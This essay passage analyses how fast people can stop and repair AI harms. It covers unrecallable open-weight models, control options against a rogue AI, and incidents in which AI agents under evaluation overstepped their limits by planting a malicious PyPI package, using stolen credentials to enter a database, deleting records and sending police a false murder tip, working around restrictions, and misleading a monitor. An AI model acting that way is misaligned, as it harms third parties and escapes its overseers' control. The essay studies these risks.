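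The developer can't delete private copies, see what people are doing with them, or make anyone install the corrected version, and it usually doesn't know how many copies there are. OpenAI acknowledged this in the model card, or technical description, for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. It warned that determined attackers could retrain the models to remove their safeguards, and that the company would then be unable to add new protections or revoke access.

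A corrected model works like a software patch only when users want the fault fixed. A hospital running a model that gives wrong drug doses wants the correction and will install it eventually. But if a model helps people break into computers, the users who matter most are those who want that help. They will keep the old version and may make more copies. For this kind of fault, R never ends as long as the response means withdrawing the model.

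People can still respond in other ways, such as fixing the security flaws that the model helps attackers exploit, preferably with a head start like the one Project Glasswing gave defenders.

Testing before release is also worth more when a model can't be rolled back. Suppose a fault does the same harm every day, and would last five days in a hosted model but two years in copies of an open one. A test that catches the fault then prevents 146 times as much harm in the open model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried the attack by retraining the larger model for dangerous work in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk.

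The permanence of an open model also has a benefit, because nobody can take the model away from a hospital that depends on it or a user who is fond of it.

### What an agent leaves behind

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating software, such as filling in web pages or running programs. Its developer can usually stop it in seconds, but stopping it does not undo any changes it has already made on someone else's computer.

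Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case of this. Anthropic was testing how well its model Claude Mythos 5 could hack. It told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model wrote a malicious package, ready-made code for other programs to use, and uploaded it to PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get such code.

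PyPI's automatic security system removed the package after about an hour. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malicious code. The package sent the company's login credentials to a place where Claude could collect them, and Anthropic later reported that Claude had used them to get into the company's database.

Removing the package stopped anyone else from downloading it, but only the affected companies could do the recovery. A company can cancel a stolen password and issue a new one in minutes, but it also has to find out what the intruder did with the old one. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. The company might be able to restore the records from a backup, but it can't undo the copying.

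None of this repair could start until somebody noticed the incidents. Anthropic began reviewing its tests on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in by its own models. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day, had found three incidents by the next day, and told the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and they were still repairing the damage with its help on 30 July.

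The first search covered about 141,000 test runs. Anthropic did it quickly, partly to disclose the incidents soon, and missed a set of transcripts, the records of what a model did. Staff found that set in August, and it contained a fourth break-in from January, about seven months earlier. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Reading each of those for one minute would take a person about 77 years of full-time work, so AI can also shorten the response. The wider search found no other case as serious.

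But an AI reviewer can have its own weaknesses. When Anthropic tested its new after-the-fact monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the PyPI case because Claude's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. They would shorten R more, since a blocked upload needs no clean-up.

Repairing the model has taken longest. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, and sealing the test environment is a quick remedy for such a failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Two newer models are better but far from fixed. In a simulated repeat of the exercise, they were willing to do serious harm about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

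### A false murder tip

On the night of 18 July 2026, during another Anthropic test, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for information about the case, and the model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description nearby. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions forbade anything destructive but did not rule out submitting forms.

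Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The 81 days divide up as follows:

| Stage | Date in 2026 | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Claude submits the tip | 18 July | 0 |
| Anthropic finds it and ends the test process | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | 7 October | 81 |
| Police meet Anthropic and locate the tip | 8 October | 82 |

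The tip was easy to undo once the police knew about it. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came before anyone had noticed, but the other nine days are harder to excuse. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. But the company already knew enough on 28 September to shut the test down, and it could have sent the police a short warning without waiting for the rest of the review.

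The tip did little harm because the police system had marked it as spam and no detective saw it. This friction was protective, but it also kept the tip from the only people outside Anthropic who might have questioned it. They would have had trouble checking it, since it asked the police to get in touch but gave no name or contact details. If a detective had acted on it, repairing the damage would have meant working out which later decisions in the case depended on a witness who did not exist.

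Mistakes also accumulate when they go unnoticed for a long time. Novaknown, drawing on press reports, says Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. Officials processed none of them. If Anthropic had promptly found the May application or the July tip, it might have changed its tests before August.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places the tip among cases with minimal real-world effects, which it describes as much less serious than the break-ins. That seems fair. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that most of the behaviour is what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. Anthropic is changing its training to make this rarer.

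The developer in these cases keeps records of its tests and searched them. A small business that lets an agent send emails and place orders may have no such records, and may learn of a mistake only when a supplier complains. But Anthropic ran the hacking tests without the safeguards on its public products, which it says would have blocked the break-ins. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how long noticing and repair can take than of how often ordinary agents go wrong.

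### Replacing a model that people depend on

In the cases so far, the people withdrawing the model could manage without it. An organisation that uses a model every day also has to put something in its place.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Most agencies were to stop immediately, but the Defense Department and some others had six months to phase the products out. The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a company's products in government work.

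An office worker who uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch to another the same afternoon. Replacing a model inside other software takes longer, because programmers have to rewrite the instructions they had tailored to the old model, connect the new one to the same databases, and test whether it makes different mistakes. The Defense Department used Claude on classified networks, where a replacement also needs security approval before it can handle secret material.

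As with broken computers, the time needed to replace a faulty model depends on repair capacity. If an agency has 60 programs built on one model and can convert and test ten a month, it needs six months, even if it buys access to the new model on the first day. An agency that already keeps a second model approved and tested for its most important programs could switch those first, but it pays for this every year, even if it never has to switch.

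The courts then made it unclear whether agencies had to replace Claude. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order in March, and in August the court found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. An agency that moved quickly in March could have spent money on an unnecessary change, while one that waited for the courts had less time left if the government won. The six months the government allowed therefore do not measure how long replacement takes.

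Agencies could keep using Claude during the phase-out because the dispute was about terms of use, not a malfunction. If a model were giving dangerous answers, they would have to work without one until the replacement was ready, or keep the faulty model for some tasks and check its output by hand.

Customers' dependence on a model can also delay the developer's decision to withdraw it. OpenAI was able to return ChatGPT's users to the version of GPT-4o they had been using a week before. If the only safe choice had been to switch the service off, OpenAI would have had a reason to wait for more evidence, because its customers needed the service, and the fault would have lasted longer.

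The times for the four situations, with two cases for agents, are these:

| Situation | Time until the harm stops spreading | Time until repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model: GPT-4o, April 2025 | Reduced after about three days; stopped after about five | About five days for the model; unknown for users who acted on its advice |
| Open weights | Depends on hosting companies for the copies they run; no limit for private copies | No complete repair by the developer; others can strengthen their defences |
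| Agent: package on PyPI, 2026 | About an hour | Affected organisations still at work on 30 July, three days after Anthropic told them |
| Agent: false police tip, 2026 | 72 days until Anthropic ended the test | 82 days until the police located the tip, one of them after they knew of it |
| Dependent organisation: US government, 2026 | Immediate for most agencies under the order, before the courts stepped in | Up to six months allowed; the time actually needed is unknown |

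## Does friction give time against an AI catastrophe?

A flattering chatbot and a false police tip did limited damage while their makers worked out what had gone wrong. A catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a very large number of people or takes control of society away from them, might not leave anyone that chance. The best-known argument that people would have time to prevent one comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. The reassuring part of their case runs roughly like this:

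1. AI does good and harm mainly when people put it to use, not when a company develops it.
2. Putting it to use takes decades, because companies have to build products, people have to change how they work, and organisations and laws have to adapt.
3. Where mistakes are dangerous it takes longer still, because a system first has to prove reliable in less important work.
4. People therefore have many points at which they can notice a problem and step in.
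5. Defences outside the AI model, such as email filters and checks on who buys dangerous materials, can deal with most misuse. They would also help against a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

If all this is right, society can keep AI under control without drastic measures, such as restricting who may build it.

Electricity is the main example for the second step. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity barely showed in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around it. For the third step, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program from the health-software company Epic that predicts which patients have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics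 for the sepsis, which doesn't help detect an illness the doctor hasn't noticed. Failures like this give hospitals a good reason to adopt complex AI slowly, but this program also reached patients before anyone found the fault.

The first three steps are about the deadline T. The fourth follows only if the response time R is shorter than T, and slow adoption of AI doesn't ensure that. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that responses can be slow and discuss the "pacing problem", in which regulation fails to keep up with technology. They leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified abilities and needs a deeper treatment.

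### What the authors clarified in 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), Thompson asked whether AI really is a normal technology. He accepted that it would affect jobs slowly but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that they had made two separate arguments, and that slow adoption supports only the one about the economy.

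Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They say explicitly that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while a company must first retrain staff and satisfy its lawyers.

Steps 2 and 3 therefore offer no protection against misuse, so the argument depends on step 5 alone. Narayanan and Kapoor call the remedy resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For computers, they want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, and rewards for people who report flaws. For biology, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

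They prefer this to keeping powerful models out of most people's hands. Nuclear controls work, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, so they expect restrictions to delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months at most. They accept some restrictions, such as testing models before release, which they consider mild and which could give defenders useful time. They object most to measures that act on harms nobody has demonstrated, burden companies that did not cause them, and bypass ordinary lawmaking.

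Narayanan and Kapoor take their historical evidence from the internet. For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that find software flaws far faster than a person can, and defenders have made them a standard tool. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early years were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

They acknowledge a weakness in relying on resilience, which needs Congress to legislate and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and somebody to warn the hospitals and schools. They describe the US government as hampered by vetoes and procedures that have accumulated over decades, and its record on resilience as underwhelming. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules for AI companies.

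This institutional friction slows the response, and two leading defenders of the reassuring view say it is severe. Their position on misuse is therefore mostly advice about what would work if governments did it. Their argument that companies adopt AI slowly is not a reason to feel safe from AI-assisted attacks.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to the first essay, had encouraged that reading to some extent. It says that both benefits and risks arise at deployment, that this gives people "many points of leverage", and that the speed of AI development is therefore less of a worry. But it also says that the economic and safety arguments hardly overlap and that a reader can accept one without the other.

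### What the critics say

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, whereas the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis program, but a doctor can ask a chatbot about a patient today without telling anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

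Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 per cent of doctors used AI to help with diagnosis in 2024. The two surveys presumably asked different questions. The guide also argues that access to a tool is weak evidence of use, since fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on a given day almost a year after their release. Hours of use are a sensible measure for the economy, but they matter much less for a catastrophe, since one group of attackers may need a model for only a few weeks.

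AI Futures Project also points out that its scenario depends on only three adopters: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use a new model internally before anyone else has it. The US Defense Department had signed $800 million of contracts with AI companies by mid-2025. *AI as Normal Technology* excludes military AI from its analysis.

The deepest disagreement is about AI that improves AI. The critics expect this to produce vastly more capable systems within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main limits are experiments, laws and human habits, which a better design can't remove. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself.

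*Lab vs. Life*, a more sympathetic analysis, reduces their position to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general that it stops behaving like earlier technologies. The choice is for people to keep supervising AI even when it would be cheaper not to. The choice matters because some friction is only human caution. A company can't get an electrical transformer delivered two years sooner just by deciding to, but it can immediately stop reviewing what its AI does, and it has a reason to if a competitor has already stopped.

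### Cyberattack

Friction gives the least protection against cyberattacks. An attacker with a working exploit can send it to thousands of machines at once, while defenders have to install patches, visit broken equipment and order parts.

Attackers do face some friction. In Ukraine in 2015, they spent months inside power companies' networks before they cut the power. But that work was mostly thinking and typing, which AI can speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders know their own systems better and can examine them first. That seems right for a company that writes and updates its own software, but a small hospital runs software with the same flaws as everyone else's and may have nobody to install the fix.

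But a successful attack only causes a catastrophe if the outage is wide and outlasts the reserves that keep people alive. Suppose an attack disables 2,000 substations, repair crews can restore 200 a day, and hospitals and waterworks have four days of generator fuel. Repairing all the substations takes ten days, so 1,200 are still down when the fuel runs out. If only 600 of them supply essential services and the crews start with those, they finish in three days, a day before the fuel runs out. A printed list of those 600 sites could help more than a much faster way of finding the attackers' code.

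Governments might also lose time working out whom to blame. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Proper attribution emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. A president can hardly ask another country for help while suspecting it of the attack, although technicians can disconnect a machine without knowing who attacked it.

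### An engineered pathogen

In a biological attack, friction mostly slows the attacker before the release and the defenders after it. The attacker has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master laboratory skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. AI can explain a procedure, but it can't make cells grow much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to strengthen the checks before the release, when refusing an order for DNA can stop the attack.

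These months help only if somebody is checking. If the attacker works in secret and passes every check, the response starts when doctors recognise the disease, so a two-year project gives no more warning than a two-week one.

Once released, the pathogen spreads through ordinary contact, while the defenders have to do slow laboratory work. The 100 Days Mission, which Britain launched in 2021, aims to have vaccines ready for first authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a new threat. The first COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days. Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Realising the 100 Days Mission*, cite modelling suggesting that vaccines within 100 days would have prevented more than 8.3 million deaths.

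Even 100 days is long for something that grows exponentially. Suppose there are 100 cases when doctors recognise a new virus. If the total doubles every five days, it reaches about 105 million by day 100. If it doubles every ten days, it reaches only about 102,000. Halving the speed of spread cuts cases by a factor of about a thousand, which no plausible improvement in vaccine development could match alone. Masks, tests and staying at home are useful friction, as long as laboratory and factory staff can still get to work. Most people would wait longer than 100 days for a dose, because day 100 is when large-scale manufacture can begin.

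IPPS, the secretariat that tracks the mission, reported in January that the world can't yet meet the target in many areas and that research funding had continued to fall, most steeply for treatments (*Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*, 2026). In September, Ethiopia, Norway and Britain pledged $240 million to CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development (CEPI, 2026).

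In 2026, the Bundibugyo virus, for which no licensed vaccine existed, caused an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, write that the international emergency declaration came 12 days after the first reports to the World Health Organization, compared with 138 days in the West African epidemic of 2014. Researchers gave the first volunteers an experimental vaccine 80 days after the first reported case. But this was a Phase 1 trial, the earliest stage of testing in people, so an authorised vaccine was still some way off.

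By 13 September the outbreak had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026) calls it the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak on record. Violence in the region made the response harder, so the outbreak may be a poor guide to what a peaceful country could do. But Ebola spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, and an attacker who chose an airborne virus would probably leave less time to respond.

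Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues find that the barriers to a faster response are often operational rather than technical. Many of the necessary laboratories, factories and transport services exist, but they lack enough funding, coordination and practice to work together quickly. They recommend arranging funding in advance and agreeing that when one trusted regulator grants emergency approval, others will shorten their own reviews. People can remove this kind of friction before an outbreak without skipping a safety test.

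### Seizing power in the physical world

Friction protects people best against AI systems that try to take physical control. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people currently supply all three. An AI system that needed a new data centre would have to wait years for electrical transformers, like everybody else. Even the AI Futures Project accepts that AI faces more barriers where it needs robots and refitted factories, though it expects AI to help overcome them.

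One objection is that an AI system wouldn't have to build everything itself. If its work is profitable, people will build its power stations and connect it to factories, armies and government offices. They would see a successful business, so the time spent on construction would not warn them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect testing to catch dangerous systems before they reach such important roles. For example, a robot that breaks traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would never get a more important job. Testing can catch a system that misbehaves openly, but one that behaves well only during tests is harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem that AI itself will help to solve.

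Slow adoption can also slow the response. Suppose an AI system could prevent its own removal after ten years, and each year of use adds six months to the time organisations need to replace it. If they start after four years, replacement takes two years and they finish in time, but if they start after eight, it takes four and they finish two years late. The latest they can safely start is after six years and eight months. After seven years, people might feel reassured because the deadline is still three years away, but replacement would take three and a half.

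The routes compare as follows:

| Route | What slows the harm | What slows the response | Side that friction slows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Learning how each target works | Patching, site visits, spare parts | The response |
| Pathogen before release | Materials, equipment, laboratory skill | Setting up checks and noticing suspicious orders | The harm, if the checks work |
| Pathogen after release | Masks, isolation, fewer contacts | Trials, manufacture, distribution | Usually the response |
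| Physical seizure of power | Factories, energy, human labour | Recognising the danger, agreeing to act, replacing the system | The harm at first, perhaps the response later |

### If everything else has failed

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, considers three options the United States could pursue quickly and alone if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world.

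The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Buildings would shield many computers, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field strength to about a tenth. The pulse could ruin the electricity grid but leave much of the hardware in data centres intact. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer warns that the pulse would be extremely counterproductive if the AI survived it, because people would have crippled the computers, telephones and power they needed to keep fighting.

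The second option is to shut down the internet. Stopping the announcements that tell networks where to send data would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States. Disabling DNS, which translates names into numerical addresses, looks easier, since 9 of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered in the United States. Stored copies of the addresses would keep most names working for about a day. After that, people would struggle to use the internet, but a capable AI might use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and data would probably still get through by other routes.

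Even a successful shutdown would, in Vermeer's words, "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and coordinate that work across the world without the internet. Facebook's engineers also lost their tools when the company's network went down in 2021, but they could drive to their own buildings to repair it. A government that wanted the option of a shutdown would need to arrange radio links, printed instructions and meeting places beforehand.

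The third option is to release other AI programs to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs or to hunt it down. These programs could work as fast as the rogue AI, and the hunters could use whole data centres. But restrictions that keep such a program under human control might also make it too weak to win, and without them it could become a second danger. Vermeer thinks this option is more likely to work than the others, but calls it highly speculative.

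The study leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to one data centre, which Vermeer thinks are likely to be critical. It therefore gives no reason to think that people would be helpless against an AI that had not yet spread. The findings concern what happens after containment has failed, and they suggest that early containment is much more valuable than any last resort.

### Laws that take time to start

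In 2023 American officials could protect bank depositors within a weekend because Congress had given them the power years before. No comparable federal law covers dangerous AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones, but none was law on 4 December.

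Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best ones, as the AI Security Institute estimates, the hacking abilities of March 2027's best models would be freely available by October 2027, eleven months before most of the law took effect. Congress could let the simplest powers take effect at once, such as the power to halt a release in an emergency, and leave the rest for later, since a new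 regulator needs time to hire staff and write rules.

Requiring approval before release adds friction that slows the spread of a dangerous model. This is most useful for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. But the requirement could also delay a repair, so a company that discovers its model gives dangerous advice should be able to return to an approved earlier version without waiting for permission.

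### Will AI speed up repair more than harm?

AI helps both attackers and defenders, but only with work a computer can do. Suppose both learn of a flaw on the same day. The attackers need 30 days, of which 27 are computer work. The defenders need 20 days, with 8 to diagnose the problem and write a fix and 12 for approvals and visits to equipment. Now suppose AI makes the computer work on both sides ten times faster.

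| | Before AI (days) | With AI (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (T) | 27 + 3 = 30 | 2.7 + 3 = 5.7 |
| Response (R) | 8 + 12 = 20 | 0.8 + 12 = 12.8 |
| Window (W) | 10 | −7.1 |

The defenders are faster than before, but they are now a week too late. If the defenders alone had the AI, they would have 17.2 days to spare, which is why a head start is so valuable to them. The result reverses when the attackers' work is mostly physical. If 27 of their 30 days were laboratory work, AI would shorten the attack only to 27.3 days, and the window would grow to 14.5 days. The same advance in AI could therefore make people safer from one kind of attack and less safe from another.

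The figures are invented, but they show where to look for delays. AI can already search logs, find faults and draft patches. People still have to replace a burnt-out controller, get a locked building opened, give volunteers a vaccine and wait for their immune systems to respond. They also have to decide whether to trust a fix. Handing that decision to an AI model saves time only if the model's judgement is good.

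AI might help with some of the manual work too. Most office workers could not have followed the twelve steps that repaired a computer after the CrowdStrike outage. With an assistant on their phones to guide them through each step, many probably could have, so a company with 50 technicians might have thousands of people able to do the repair. More computers could then be repaired at once, though each repair would be no faster. The assistant wouldn't work if it ran on the network that had gone down, so the company would need a copy that works offline.

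### What each side would have to show

Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that the defences will be ready before attackers have the models. The slow electrification of factories can't show this, but drills could. A hospital without security staff could record how long it takes to install an urgent fix. Governments could give laboratories an unfamiliar but harmless virus and count the days until a vaccine was ready for trials. An agency that relies on one AI model could switch it off for a week. If the times were well below the likely deadlines, and stayed there as the models improved, worried people would have good reason to relax.

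Their critics would have to describe a complete route to catastrophe, say how long each step would take, and show that AI shortens the slowest steps. Evidence that doctors and programmers have taken up AI quickly isn't enough. For a pathogen, they could point to a safe trial in which beginners with AI complete laboratory work that beginners without it can't. For a seizure of power, they would have to explain how the AI keeps its supply of electricity and spare parts while people can still cut it off.

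Critics who want to restrict AI models also have to show that the restrictions would take effect in time. A licensing law has to get through the same Congress as a programme to protect hospitals. It then needs rules and inspectors, and would probably face a few years of court cases.
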